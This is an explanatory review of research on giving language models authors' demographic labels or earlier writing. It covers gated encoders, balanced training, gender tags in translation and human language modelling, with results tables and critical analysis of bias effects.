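Training a model further on one group's writing changes it for every user. A developer can instead label each text with its author's demographic group, so that the model handles the text differently depending on the group.

The simplest method adds the group label to the input, either as numbers combined with those for the text or as a word such as "FEMALE" in front of the sentence. During training, the model learns how much weight to give the label. A more elaborate method gives each group its own encoder, a part of the network that converts text into numbers, and sends each text through the encoder for its author's group. Some models combine a group label with the author's earlier texts.

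Researchers can also train a model to predict the label alongside its main task, hoping it will learn how each group writes. *EmpathBERT* (2021), for example, describes a version of BERT that learned to predict writers' demographic attributes as well as the empathy in their texts. A model trained this way does not need labels for new writers.

### Whether group labels improve accuracy

Early research on group labels was mainly about accuracy. In *Demographic Factors Improve Classification Performance*, Hovy (2015) used customer reviews from five countries on the website Trustpilot. He trained one classifier on women's reviews and another on men's, each with its own word representations, and compared them with a classifier trained on both. He did the same for reviewers under 35 and over 45. The classifiers predicted a review's sentiment, its topic, and the reviewer's other attribute (age for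 the gender models, gender for the age models). The scores below are F1 scores averaged over the five countries. F1 runs from 0 to 100 and penalises both missed cases and false alarms.

| Task | Without gender | With gender | Without age | With age |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 61.92 | 62.16 | 55.89 | 56.44 |
| Topic | 55.95 | 56.43 | 53.22 | 53.26 |
| Other attribute | 59.15 | 59.53 | 57.05 | 57.59 |

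All six averages rose, but by about half a point at most. Of the 30 individual comparisons, 23 improved, eight of them significantly. One got significantly worse. Giving the model the author's age lowered the score for German topics from 56.91 to 55.41.

In Hovy's data, women gave more positive ratings than men, and the most common topic was pets for women and computers for men. To stop a model from guessing the rating or topic from gender, he used equal numbers of positive, neutral and negative reviews, and the same number of reviews on each topic from both groups. The small gains may well come from real differences in how men and women write. But he reported a single score for both groups, so his results don't show whether the performance gap between them narrowed.

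Hung, Lauscher and colleagues (2022), in *Can Demographic Factors Improve Text Classification?*, repeated the test with transformers, the type of network behind current language models. They further trained a multilingual version of BERT on Trustpilot reviews, with the author's group as a second training target. The model had to fill in hidden words and also predict the author's gender or age group. With $L_t$ as the error on task $t$, training minimised

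$$\sum_{t\in\{\text{words},\,\text{group}\}}\left(\frac{L_t}{2\sigma_t^2}+\log\sigma_t\right)$$

The model learns each $\sigma_t$, which represents how noisy task $t$ is, so the noisier task counts for less. The logarithm prevents training from reducing the total simply by making every $\sigma_t$ very large.

Most of the improvement came from the further training on reviews. To separate out its effect, one model was trained on the same reviews without predicting the author's group. On sentiment, the original model scored 67.0, the model trained without group labels scored 68.0, and the two versions trained to predict gender scored 68.1 and 68.6. On topics, the original scored 61.4, the model trained without group labels scored 62.2, and the gender versions scored 62.0 and 62.1.

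Some of the gain also came from extra training in the language. The gains shrank further when Hung and colleagues started from versions of BERT built for a single language. For age, training without labels gave better results than training with them (62.9 against 62.4 and 61.8 on sentiment). Further training on social media posts or blogs instead of reviews lowered the scores, even with gender labels.

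Hung and colleagues conclude that demographic information had a negligible effect, although they found a general benefit from gender labels in their own regression analysis. Both findings are compatible with a small effect of gender on sentiment, around half a point. Their results also suggest that the method taught the model little about the groups. The models trained to predict authors' ages were later worse at that task than the model trained without labels, scoring 60.5 and 60.0 against 62.5 on one of the two test sets. The experiment is therefore better evidence against this training method than against group information in general.

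The paper also reports separate scores for men and women, which allows a rough check for bias against writers. The original model scored 2.7 points higher on sentiment in women's reviews than in men's. The gap was 2.3 points after further training without labels and 2.7 or 2.4 points after training with gender labels, so the labels had no noticeable effect on it.

### A gated model that amplified bias

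Han, Baldwin and Cohn (2021), in *Balancing out Bias*, designed a model that uses the label as an input and tested it specifically for bias. It has one encoder for all writers and an additional one for each group. They call it "gated" because the label switches on one group encoder and switches off the rest. Let $x$ be the text, $E$ the shared encoder, $E_j$ the encoder for group $j$, and $C$ the classifier that makes the final decision. With $g_j$ equal to 1 for the author's group and 0 for the others, the prediction is

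$$\hat y=C\Big(E(x),\ \sum_j g_jE_j(x)\Big)$$

The shared encoder can learn what holds for everyone, and each group encoder can learn what is particular to that group.

The experiments used two datasets, MOJI and BIOS. MOJI consists of tweets in African American English or Standard American English, which the model must classify as happy or sad. The correct answer comes from an emoji that researchers removed from the tweet, and the "race" label comes from the dialect. The 100,000 training tweets are split equally between the dialects but deliberately skewed by sentiment, so that 80 percent of those in African American English are happy and 80 percent of those in Standard American English are sad. BIOS is the collection of online biographies that De-Arteaga and colleagues used, and the model must identify each person's occupation from 28 options. The gender label is that of the person described,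 who may not have written the biography.

In the table, the gap is the root-mean-square difference in true positive rates between the two groups, in percentage points.

| Model | MOJI accuracy | MOJI gap | BIOS accuracy | BIOS gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 71.6 | 31.0 | 82.3 | 16.0 |
| Gated | 64.8 | 65.2 | 82.4 | 19.2 |
| Balanced training | 74.0 | 21.5 | 79.4 | 9.7 |
| Balanced training and gated | 74.9 | 13.8 | 79.4 | 9.2 |
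| Adversarial removal | 74.3 | 22.2 | 81.1 | 12.7 |
| Adversarial removal, several adversaries | 74.5 | 18.5 | 81.1 | 12.6 |

Without balanced training, the gated model more than doubled the gap on MOJI and widened it on BIOS. In Han and colleagues' results, accuracy rose by 0.1 points on BIOS but fell by 6.8 points on MOJI, although they write that it rose on both.

This fall makes sense if the test tweets do not share the skew of the training tweets. Suppose the test set has equal numbers of all four combinations of dialect and mood, and the gap is about the same for happy and sad tweets. The standard model must then have been right about 87 percent of the time on tweets that fit the training pattern and 56 percent of the time on those that break it. For the gated model, which is given the label, the first figure would have risen to about 97 percent and the second fallen to 32 percent,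 well below the 50 percent expected from guessing.

### Why a label amplifies a skew

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for combining evidence with prior probabilities, shows how this can happen. For a text $x$ by an author from group $g$,

$$\frac{P(\text{happy}\mid x,g)}{P(\text{sad}\mid x,g)}=\frac{P(x\mid\text{happy},g)}{P(x\mid\text{sad},g)}\times\frac{P(\text{happy}\mid g)}{P(\text{sad}\mid g)}$$

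The first factor on the right measures the evidence from the text by how much more likely a happy member of the group is to write the text than a sad one. The second is the ratio of happy to sad messages from that group, which a model learns from its training data.

Suppose the text favours "happy" by 2 to 1, whoever wrote it. The training odds of "happy" to "sad" are 4 to 1 in group A and 1 to 4 in group B, as for the two dialects in MOJI. For an author in A, the combined odds are 2 × 4, or 8 to 1, a probability of 89 percent. For an author in B, they are 2 × 1/4, or 1 to 2, a probability of 33 percent. The model therefore classifies the same words as happy for the author in A and sad for the author in B. If the training odds were even in both groups, the probability would be 67 percent for both authors.

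A model without the label can make the same mistake to a lesser degree, because it can often guess the group from the author's style. If the style suggests group A with 75 percent certainty, the training data imply a 65 percent chance that the message is happy, and the text raises this to 79 percent. Supplying the label removes the remaining doubt about the group, so the skew has its full effect on the prediction.

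The skew does the most damage when the text is ambiguous. If a text favours "happy" by 100 to 1, the same calculation gives 99.8 percent for an author in A and 96 percent for one in B, so the label hardly matters. *When Does Demographic Information Help?* (2026) describes a hate speech detector that uses demographic information more when the text leaves more doubt. The researchers first train a model on the text alone and freeze it. They then train a small second component to correct the model's predictions using demographic information, giving more weight to the ambiguous examples. The system predicts how different annotators will judge a comment, so this information describes readers rather than authors. If the same design used authors' labels, it would apply the correction where a skewed base rate can change the answer, so a developer would need to balance the data first.

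The formula also shows how a label could legitimately help, since the evidence from the text can depend on the group. Suppose a phrase favours "happy" by 2 to 1 among writers in A and by 3 to 1 among writers in B. A model with even training odds will give "happy" a probability of 67 percent for A and 75 percent for B, which reflects how each group uses the phrase. Balanced training evens out the training odds without removing this difference, so it makes sense to combine it with a label.

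### What balanced training changed

Han and colleagues balanced their data so that both groups counted equally within each class. One method is to weight the examples. If $n_y$ is the number of examples in class $y$, $n_{y,g}$ the number of those from group $g$, and $k$ the number of groups, each example gets the weight

$$w_{y,g}=\frac{n_y}{k\,n_{y,g}}$$

The MOJI training data has 50,000 happy tweets, 40,000 in African American English and 10,000 in Standard American English. Each tweet in the larger set gets a weight of 50,000 / (2 × 40,000), or 0.625, and each tweet in the smaller set gets 2.5, so both sets count as 25,000 tweets. The other method deletes examples from the larger set until the two are the same size.

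On MOJI, weighting reduced the gap from 31.0 to 21.5 points and raised accuracy from 71.6 to 74.0 percent. Adding the gate further reduced the gap to 13.8 points and raised accuracy to 74.9 percent. The label therefore reduced the gap once the data were balanced, although it had doubled the gap with skewed data. The gated model has about three times as many parameters as the standard one, but enlarging the standard model made almost no difference, so size does not explain the improvement.

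On BIOS, the gate added little to balanced training. It reduced the gap from 9.7 to 9.2, within the variation between runs, and left accuracy unchanged. Balanced training itself lowered accuracy by 2.9 points. Balancing here meant deleting examples, which left only about 37,000 of 257,000 biographies for training. Weighting the examples instead kept them all, but gave a larger gap (13.9) and lower accuracy (75.7). Balancing only the total numbers of men and women changed little, because the bias comes from the link between gender and particular occupations.

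An experiment in the paper's appendix weakens the case for using the label as an input. Han and colleagues overcorrected the MOJI data so that the training tweets had a mild skew in the opposite direction. With weighting and no gate, this reduced the gap to 11.3 points at an accuracy of 74.5 percent. That gap is smaller than with balanced training and the gate, and the model needs no information about new writers. The researchers call the experiment preliminary, and they picked the amount of overcorrection that gave the best test results, so the figures probably make the method look better than it is. Still, developers may be able to get much of the benefit by using labels only during training.

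### Writers whose group is unknown

The gated model normally needs each new author's group as an input. When the group is missing, Han and colleagues give every group encoder equal weight, which approximates averaging the predictions the model would make for each group. In the example above, the prediction would be about 61 percent, the average of 89 and 33 percent, whichever group the author belongs to.

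A model can still use the group after averaging, because the text can reveal it. When Han and colleagues averaged the encoders of the gated model trained on skewed MOJI data, the gap was 30.2 points, about the same as the standard model's 31.0. MOJI's group labels come from dialect, so every tweet contains strong evidence of its group label. Averaging worked better on BIOS, where it reduced the gap from the standard model's 16.0 points to 11.6, though accuracy also fell from 82.3 to 80.8 percent.

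When the label is available, a developer can also adjust how much weight each encoder gets. Han and colleagues chose the weights that gave the smallest gap on a separate set of labelled examples, as long as accuracy stayed above a threshold. This produced their smallest gap on MOJI, 7.1 points, with 73.5 percent accuracy and no balanced training. For both groups, most of the weight went to the other group's encoder (64 percent for one group and 99 percent for the other). The skew in the wrong encoder more likely cancelled out the skew in the rest of the model, since the model can hardly have interpreted writers' language better by treating them as members of the wrong group.

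### Comparison with adversarial removal

Adversarial removal is meant to strip information about the author's group from the model instead of supplying it. On MOJI, balanced training with the gate had higher accuracy (74.9 against 74.5 percent) and a smaller gap (13.8 against 18.5 points) than the strongest adversarial method. On BIOS, it had a smaller gap (9.2 against 12.6 points) but lower accuracy (79.4 against 81.1 percent).

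Han and colleagues conclude that their method outperforms the adversarial one on both datasets. For BIOS, this conclusion depends on a score that combines accuracy and fairness. The score is the distance from a hypothetical model with the best accuracy and the smallest gap that any method achieved. A 1 percent loss of accuracy counts as much as a 1 percent loss of fairness, so a user who cares more about accuracy could reasonably prefer adversarial removal.

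The gated model also had the advantage of receiving every test author's group label, which the adversarial models did not get. Without the gate, balanced training left a larger gap on MOJI than the strongest adversarial method did (21.5 against 18.5). Han and colleagues acknowledge that later work got better results from that adversarial method by tuning it more thoroughly. The clearest advantage of balanced training is its speed. On MOJI, it took slightly less time than training the standard model, while the two adversarial methods took 36 and 109 times as long as the standard model.

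The two approaches can also be combined. Balancing the MOJI data by deleting examples before applying the strongest adversarial method reduced that method's gap from 18.5 to 14.3 points, but accuracy fell from 74.5 to 72.2 percent.

### Translation, where the label can settle the answer

The correct translation of a sentence sometimes depends on the speaker's gender, whereas in sentiment analysis a writer's group does not show whether the writer is happy. For example, "I am happy" becomes "Je suis heureux" in French if a man says it and "Je suis heureuse" if a woman does. A translation system that isn't given the speaker's gender usually produces the form that is more common in its training data.

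Vanmassenhove, Hardmeier and Way (2019), in *Getting Gender Right in Neural Machine Translation*, put a tag giving the speaker's gender in front of each English sentence in a collection of European Parliament speeches. About two thirds of the sentences came from men. The paper measures quality with BLEU, which scores a translation from 0 to 100 by its overlap with a human one. With the tag, the score for translation into French rose from 37.32 to 38.57 on first-person sentences by women, and from 39.00 to 39.66 on those by men. The larger gain for women narrowed the gap from 1.68 to 1.09 points.

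BLEU covers every word, so it is a crude measure of gender errors. Gaido, Savoldi and colleagues (2020), in *Breeding Gender-aware Direct Speech Translation Systems*, counted the correct gender forms instead. Their systems translate recorded English speech into Italian or French without first transcribing it. They labelled more than 2,000 speakers of TED talks by the pronouns in their profiles, then compared a system without labels, a single system with a gender tag, and a pair of systems, one further trained on women's talks and the other on men's. The table shows the percentage of correct forms in Italian. It covers only the gender-marked words that the researchers could check, which were 54 to 62 percent of the total.

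| System | Feminine forms | Masculine forms | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| No label | 33.6 | 80.5 | 56.3 |
| One system with a tag | 69.8 | 63.7 | 66.8 |
| Separate systems | 79.8 | 95.1 | 87.0 |

Without a label, the system used the wrong form for women about two-thirds of the time, even though its input included their voices. Author information clearly reduced this bias against speakers. With separate systems, the difference between masculine and feminine forms fell from 47 to 15 points, and general translation quality stayed about the same. The French results were similar.

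Gaido and colleagues also swapped the labels. When they sent women's speech to the system for men, 94 percent of the Italian forms were masculine, and when they sent men's speech to the system for women, 65 percent were feminine. This sensitivity to the label would be a sign of bias in a sentiment classifier, but it is useful in translation, for example to a transgender woman whose voice a system would otherwise classify as a man's. The single system with a tag was less reliable. When the tag and the voice conflicted, it produced the form that matched the tag less than half the time.

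*Voice, Bias, and Coreference* (2025) helps to explain why systems without labels favour men. It reports that speech translation models detect the speaker's gender from the audio mainly through first-person words such as "I". This audio cue matters more for feminine output, while masculine output depends more on the model's built-in bias.

A gender label can also influence words that the speaker's gender does not determine. Vanmassenhove and colleagues found that their tagged system sometimes chose different vocabulary. They discuss two French translations of "I think", "je pense" and the more assertive "je crois". In the French speeches, "crois" ranks 303rd among men's most frequent words and 373rd among women's. If a system chooses "je pense" because the speaker is labelled female, it makes her sound less confident than she was. The same tag that correctly produces "heureuse" can therefore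 also introduce a stereotype.

*Addressing speaker gender bias in large scale speech translation systems* (2025) describes a way to separate the two effects. The researchers instructed GPT-4, OpenAI's large language model, to write a feminine and a masculine version of the translations of 2 million utterances, changing only the words that mark the speaker's gender. Both versions of a sentence therefore contain the same verb for "think", and if a system learns from such pairs, the label can predict the grammar but not the vocabulary. This is a form of balanced training applied to individual words.

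### Evidence and mere correlation

One can test whether a demographic label is evidence for the right answer by changing only the group and keeping the text and the author's meaning fixed. If the correct output changes, the model needs the label, as when it translates "I am happy" into French, where the form of the adjective depends on the speaker's gender. If the correct output stays the same, the label can still help the model interpret a phrase that groups use differently. Using the label is much more questionable when it adds only a base rate, such as how often a group posts happy messages.

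Using an accurate base rate can still be unfair to individuals. Suppose the odds of 1 to 4 for group B hold in the real world too. A classifier that labels B's mildly happy texts as sad will be right two times out of three, and no other rule would be more accurate for those texts. But it will be wrong about every happy person in B who writes such a text. This may not matter much to an advertiser counting moods, but it matters to someone whose application or complaint depends on the classification.

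### The theory of using group attributes

Theoretical work on prediction includes both an argument for using group labels and a warning against it. Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley make the argument in *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?* (2017). They define treatment disparity as using a person's group as a model input, and impact disparity as a difference in the model's outcomes between groups. Many methods try to avoid both by using the label in training but hiding it from the finished model.

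Lipton and colleagues simulated a hiring process to show what can go wrong when a model cannot use gender. In their data, past employers hired purely on experience, and men had 11 years on average while women had 5. The training method required similar hiring rates for both sexes, so the model used hair length in place of gender, because women tended to have longer hair. The hiring rates became nearly equal, but the model rejected several short-haired women with more than 12 years of experience and favoured long-haired men with less. The researchers found a similar problem with real applications to a master's programme, after adding artificial discrimination against women to the data. The method turned 43 acceptances into rejections, including those of five women whose other characteristics were more typical of male applicants.

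Writing style could play the same role as hair length. A model that has to give equal outcomes to Black and white authors without using their race as an input might reward features of African American English. A Black applicant who writes in Standard American English would gain nothing and might be worse off.

Lipton and colleagues prove that a rule with a separate threshold for each group is at least as accurate. With $Y=1$ for a suitable candidate, the best rule accepts a person from group $g$ when

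$$P(Y=1\mid x,g)\ge t_g$$

Once the share of each group to accept is fixed, the most accurate choice is to take the people in each group who are most likely to be suitable, because any other rule replaces some of them with less likely candidates. This argument doesn't address whether the law allows a separate threshold for each group.

The proof has limits that matter for Han and colleagues' results. It concerns equal rates of acceptance, and Lipton and colleagues say that it does not directly apply to equality of opportunity, the standard behind the gap in true positive rates. It also assumes that the probabilities are correct, but a label can distort them badly, as it did in the gated model trained on skewed tweets. *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective* (2020) objects more broadly that methods aimed only at reducing a measured disparity ignore its causes and may do harm in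 the long run.

The warning comes from Suriyakumar, Ghassemi and Ustun (2022), in *When Personalization Harms Performance*. They argue that people who disclose their group should get better predictions in return, and they turn this into two conditions. Let $R_g(h)$ be the error rate of model $h$ for group $g$, $h_0$ a model without labels, and $h_{g'}$ the personalised model when it receives the label $g'$. For all groups $g$ and $g'$,

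$$R_g(h_g)\le R_g(h_0)\qquad\text{and}\qquad R_g(h_g)\le R_g(h_{g'})$$

The first condition means that no group would do better by withholding its label, and the second means that no group would do better by giving a false label.

Ordinary training does not guarantee either condition, because it minimises the average error. In one of their examples, a model screened 1,152 patients for sleep apnoea, a breathing disorder. Adding age and sex reduced the overall error in the training data from 20.4 to 19.4 percent. The error fell from 38.1 to 26.8 percent for women under 30, but rose from 19.3 to 21.9 percent for women over 60 and from 23.9 to 26.7 percent for men under 30. This can happen when a simple model makes one adjustment for sex and another for age. If being young and being female each raise the estimated risk, the model will overestimate the risk for young women when the combination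 is harmless.

Suriyakumar and colleagues tested models on six clinical datasets. In four of them, adding labels to a simple statistical model in the standard way gave at least one group a significantly higher error rate than the conditions allow. No method of adding the labels avoided this problem in every case. Their simplest remedy is to use the model without labels for any group that adding them harms.

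These were medical records, not texts, but the first condition can be applied to Gaido and colleagues' translation systems. Adding a tag to the single system raised its overall accuracy on Italian gender forms from 56 to 67 percent, but accuracy for men fell from 80 to 64 percent, so men would have done better to withhold the tag. The separate systems were more accurate than the untagged system for both women and men.

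## Modelling an author from their earlier writing

A label such as "woman" or "over 45" gives a model the same information about millions of people. Author history, the earlier texts by the same person, can show how that person writes without anyone having to record their demographic group. Most of the research that takes this approach and makes claims about fairness comes from Nikita Soni and colleagues, mainly at Stony Brook University. They call the task human language modelling (HuLM).

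### Predicting the next word from the author's past

A standard model estimates the probability of a text by multiplying the probabilities of its words, each given the words before it. In HuLM, each probability also depends on the author. For an author's text number $t$, with words $w_{t,1}$ to $w_{t,n}$,

$$P(W_t\mid U_{1:t-1})=\prod_{i=1}^{n}P(w_{t,i}\mid w_{t,1:i-1},\,U_{1:t-1})$$

$U_{1:t-1}$ stands for whatever the model retains from the author's earlier texts. The formula would describe a standard language model if this term were the same for everyone, and a fixed personal style if it differed between people but never changed. Soni and colleagues let it change from one text to the next because people's moods and circumstances change.

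Their first model, from 2022, was the human-aware recurrent transformer (HaRT). They built it from a small version of GPT-2, a 2019 model from OpenAI that can process 1,024 tokens (words or pieces of words) at a time. The average Twitter user in their data had written more than 12,000 tokens. HaRT therefore processes an author's posts in blocks and carries a summary from each block to the next, as a vector called the "user state".

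1. The program sorts the posts by date, joins them with a marker between posts, and cuts the result into blocks of 1,024 tokens.
2. The user state starts from a generic value, an average over posts by more than 500 people.
3. In the second of the model's 12 layers, HaRT combines the user state with the vector for each word. The result determines how much weight the model gives to each earlier word in the block when it interprets the current one.
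4. After each block, HaRT updates the user state with the output of layer 11 and moves on to the next block.

With $H_i$ as the layer 11 output for block $i$, and $W_U$ and $W_H$ as weights that the model learns in training, the update is

$$U_i=\tanh(W_U\,U_{i-1}+W_H\,H_i)$$

The tanh function keeps every number in the state between −1 and 1. Suppose the state were a single number starting at 0, with $W_U=0.5$ and $W_H=1$. A first block with the value 0.8 would give a state of tanh(0.8), or 0.66. A second block with the value 0.1 would give tanh(0.5 × 0.66 + 0.1), or 0.41. The first block still affects the state, but less than before.

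A later test suggests that HaRT's user state is a poor summary of a person and is more useful for interpreting their words. In *Evaluation of LLMs-based Hidden States as Author Representations*, Soni, Chitale and colleagues (2025) tried to predict four psychological traits, including empathy and distress, from people's essays. Predictions from the user state alone had an average correlation of 0.38 with the true values. Predictions from HaRT's word vectors, which the user state had influenced, reached 0.60, compared with 0.53 for ordinary GPT-2.

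Newer models can process much longer texts, so they don't need the vector. Soni and colleagues (2026) join one author's texts from oldest to newest, with a marker between them, into a sequence of up to 8,192 tokens. The model then predicts each word from everything before it, including the author's earlier texts.

### Individual context, group context and both

In 2024, Soni and colleagues compared HaRT with models that also use group context. They trained a variant called GRIT (group and individual HaRT) to predict the next word and, from the user state, a characteristic of the author. One version of GRIT predicted age and the other predicted openness. Only the age version tests demographic information, because openness is a personality trait and not a social group in the usual sense.

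The main measure of word prediction is perplexity. For a text of $N$ tokens, it is

$$\text{PPL}=\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log P(w_i\mid\text{context})\Big)$$

A perplexity of 28 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between 28 equally likely tokens, so lower is better. In the other columns below, higher is better. The age and openness columns show correlations with the true values, and the last three columns show F1 scores.

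| Model | Author context | Perplexity | Age | Openness | Stance | Topic, under 35 | Topic, over 45 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, trained on social media | None | 36.39 | 0.839 | 0.521 | 68.60 | 69.77 | 65.43 |
| HaRT | Individual | 28.24 | 0.868 | 0.619 | 71.10 | 69.84 | 65.65 |
| GRIT, age | Both | 31.77 | 0.890 | 0.658 | 70.82 | 69.21 | 64.52 |
| GRIT, openness | Both | 30.32 | 0.884 | 0.643 | 70.07 | 66.53 | 64.84 |

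Individual context lowered perplexity by about a fifth, but some of this drop may have little to do with the author as a person. The researchers trained GPT-2 on single posts, whereas HaRT could also use the preceding posts in the same block, and almost any additional text on related subjects makes the next word easier to predict. A control with equally long stretches of other people's posts would separate the effect of extra text from the effect of modelling the author.

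Adding group context made word prediction worse but improved the estimates of age and openness. The improvement is unsurprising, since the researchers had trained GRIT to estimate both. They also tested group context without individual context, using a version of BERT trained to predict authors' ages. This model scored 69.30 and 65.00 on the two topic tests, slightly below HaRT. But the two models also differ in basic design, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of author context.

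HaRT scored highest on the document tasks, which were detecting a writer's stance on subjects such as abortion, identifying the topic of a review, and classifying the reviewer as under 35 or over 45. None of its gains over GPT-2 was statistically significant. The 2022 paper had reported the same stance scores, 68.60 for GPT-2 and 71.10 for HaRT, as significantly different, but it used a different statistical test. On topic identification, HaRT's advantage was at most 0.2 points, and author history cannot explain it because the reviews included no author history.

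Even on stance, most of the gain did not depend on the author's earlier posts. In 2022, Soni and colleagues found that HaRT scored 70.8 when given only the tweet to classify and 71.1 when also given the author's earlier posts. Most of the improvement came from how they had trained the model, so a developer could get much of it without collecting new writers' earlier texts.

### Equal accuracy at guessing age

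The 2024 paper also reports mean error disparity, the average difference in performance between pairs of age bands. For age estimation, the disparity fell from 0.215 with individual context to 0.181 when Soni and colleagues added age as group context, and to 0.185 when they added openness instead. Estimates improved in all five bands, most for the under-18s, where the correlation rose from 0.223 to 0.394. For openness estimation, the disparity rose from 0.075 with HaRT to 0.090 with the age version of GRIT, but fell to 0.072 with the openness version.

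These figures compare HaRT with GRIT but not with GPT-2, so they cannot show whether author history widens or narrows the differences between age bands. They are also weak evidence about stereotyping, because they measure whether the model guesses a person's age correctly, not how it uses the guess. Suppose an advertising system hides job adverts from people over 50. If it estimates everyone's age equally well, it will exclude older people more reliably than a system that often mistakes them for 35-year-olds.

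Even as a measure of accuracy, the correlation misses some errors. If a model guessed that everyone over 45 was exactly 15 years younger than their real age, the correlation within that age group would still be perfect.

The topic scores come closer to measuring bias against writers, because the task is unrelated to the writer's age. GPT-2 scored 4.3 points higher on reviews by people under 35 than on those by people over 45. The gap was 4.2 points for HaRT, 4.7 for the age version of GRIT and 1.7 for the openness version. The openness version's gap is smaller mainly because the model got worse at classifying younger people's reviews. The two age groups may also have written reviews of unequal difficulty, so even a model that treats both groups alike could show a gap.

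### Testing the method on a larger model

HaRT is very small by current standards. For their 2026 paper, Soni and colleagues used Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 and collected 7.1 million texts by about 118,000 authors. The texts were Amazon reviews, blogs, books, tweets, Reddit posts and answers from the website StackExchange. The researchers removed duplicates, personal identifiers and toxic text, and may also have removed some harmless African American English in the process.

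They used author history in two ways. In human-aware fine-tuning, they trained the ordinary Llama model for a particular task on texts paired with the author's earlier ones. They also created HU-Llama (human-aware Llama) by first training Llama to predict words in each author's texts joined together, then fine-tuning it in the same way. In both cases they trained only a set of additional parameters, about 0.17 percent of the total.

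The eight tasks were to predict the star rating of four kinds of review, the stance and sentiment of tweets, and bloggers' occupations and ages. Age scores are correlations and the rest are F1 scores.

| Task | Llama, no history | Llama, with history | HU-Llama, with history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 66.40 | 67.52 | 67.05 |
| Business reviews | 70.93 | 74.36 | 73.36 |
| Book reviews | 65.32 | 69.22 | 69.43 |
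| Electronics reviews | 65.26 | 68.84 | 68.22 |
| Stance | 71.37 | 69.09 | 70.77 |
| Sentiment | 76.44 | 76.07 | 75.25 |
| Occupation | 52.45 | 52.28 | 57.50 |
| Age | 0.882 | 0.916 | 0.916 |

History improved predictions of all four kinds of star rating, by up to 3.9 points without the preliminary training. The gain on business reviews appeared again when the researchers repeated the experiment with two other random starting points. The preliminary training helped most with occupation, adding about 5 points. In the repeated runs, however, the ordinary Llama also scored above 55 on occupation when given the history, so HU-Llama's advantage was much smaller.

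Using an author's earlier texts did not significantly improve results on stance or sentiment. The median author in both datasets had only one text, so there was usually little or no history to use. Sentiment scores also varied by chance, ranging from 76.35 to 79.05 over three runs without history.

Prompting was less successful than fine-tuning. The researchers gave an instruction-following version of Llama a list of the author's earlier texts and asked it to classify the new one. Adding the list raised three of the six scores and lowered the other three, all by less than 2 points. When they also included the star rating of each earlier review, the score for electronics fell to 56.44, below the 59.72 achieved with no history.

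Later models may have the same difficulty. *APeB* (2026), a benchmark for personalisation, tested whether models including OpenAI's GPT-5.2 could use people's histories to pick the items those people wanted. The models benefited little from the histories, and longer histories brought limited gains. But a user's own history worked better than a shuffled or altered one, which suggests it contains usable information about the person.

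### A reviewer who usually complains

A customer gave a Chinese restaurant five stars, writing that after the first bite they had thought "wow this tastes like it was just cooked for me" and that every order had been like this. The model predicted five stars from the review alone, but two when it also had the customer's earlier writing. In that writing, the customer had complained about the smell of a kitchen, a restaurant without refried beans and an overpriced cash machine. Soni and colleagues suggest that these complaints led the model to discount the brief praise.

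Here the model prejudged an author from their past ratings, much as a model given a group label can prejudge a member from the group's base rate. The arithmetic is the same. Suppose the wording of a review favours five stars over two by 6 to 1. If the author has given both ratings equally often, the probability of five stars is 86 percent. If they have given two stars nine times as often as five, the odds of five stars are 6 × 1/9, or 2 to 3, and the probability falls to 40 percent. The model would then predict two stars, although the wording clearly favours five.

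In other cases, the reviewer's history helped the model interpret the words. One reviewer joked that eating two of a bar's deep-fried hot dogs would put you in the emergency room, and gave the bar five stars. The model predicted one star without the history and five with it. According to the researchers, the earlier reviews show that this person expresses approval through exaggeration. The researchers chose these examples by hand, and their explanations are plausible but untested. Nobody knows how often history helps this way, or how much of the average gain comes from knowing that some people are generous with stars.

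Prejudging a habitual complainer is not social bias in itself, because it involves no group. It could become social bias if groups have different histories for unfair reasons. If restaurants serve Black customers worse, for example, those customers will have more complaints on record, and the model may discount their praise more than other people's.

### People as more than their groups

Soni and colleagues (2023) give several reasons for preferring individual histories to group labels. People belong to several groups at once, and to varying degrees. Group boundaries are often arbitrary, as when a person moves from one age band to another on a birthday. Psychologists have long argued for describing people by a mixture of continuous traits instead of sorting them into types. Everyone also has habits that none of their groups explains. The paper does not reject group information altogether,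 and it cites research in which people from more collectivist cultures described themselves more often in terms of their groups.

Research on annotators supports the claim that group labels are weak evidence about individuals. In a 2023 experiment on toxic comments, Orlikowski and colleagues compared a model that had components for annotators' real demographic groups with one that had components for randomly assigned groups. The random groups worked just as well. For women's judgements, for example, the F1 score was 62.3 with the real gender groups and 62.4 with random ones.

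Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion in *Beyond Demographics*, a larger study with a newer model. They trained Llama 3 8B to predict how 2,614 annotators would rate texts for qualities such as politeness and offensiveness. Giving the model each annotator's age, gender, race and education improved its predictions somewhat, but giving it an identification number for each annotator improved them much more. The gain from demographics occurred mainly for annotators whose combination of characteristics was unique, which let the model recognise individuals rather than learn how demographic groups rate texts. Neither demographics nor identification numbers helped it predict the ratings of people whose ratings it had not seen in training.

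These annotators were readers, and demographic groups may differ more in how they write than in how they judge a text. Even so, the results make it doubtful that a few labels can represent a person. They also reveal a weakness of the individual approach, which needs examples from each person. For HaRT's training data, Soni and colleagues kept only people with at least 50 posts and 1,000 words. If someone rarely posts, the model has little of their writing to use and will fall back on what is typical of everyone else.

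A more serious objection is that a person's history also reveals their groups. A simple classifier can estimate bloggers' ages from HU-Llama's vectors with a correlation of 0.858. Soni and colleagues write that their model does not explicitly rely on or encode personal attributes in its preliminary training. They supplied no labels, but the model can still use what it infers. People are more than their groups, which is a good reason to give a model more than a group label, but a model with richer information may still treat them as members of a group.

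Research on authorship attribution, the task of identifying who wrote an anonymous text, shows how closely a writer's individual style can be linked to their demographic group. Wyss (2025), in *(Un)fair Mistakes on Social Media*, found no bias by gender, native language or age when the true author was among the candidates. When Wyss removed the true author, so that every answer was wrong, the classifier tended to pick someone who shared the author's demographic characteristics. An investigator who used such a system without the true author on the list would therefore tend to suspect an innocent person from the same group.

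### The untested claim of greater fairness

In four papers published between 2022 and 2026, Soni and colleagues suggest that modelling authors could make language models fairer, and warn of profiling or similar misuse. In the latest paper, they write that the approach "unlocks new potential for improving fairness", but none of the paper's eight tasks measures social bias. More accurate predictions of star ratings could come with smaller or larger differences between groups of reviewers, and the paper does not break down its results by group.

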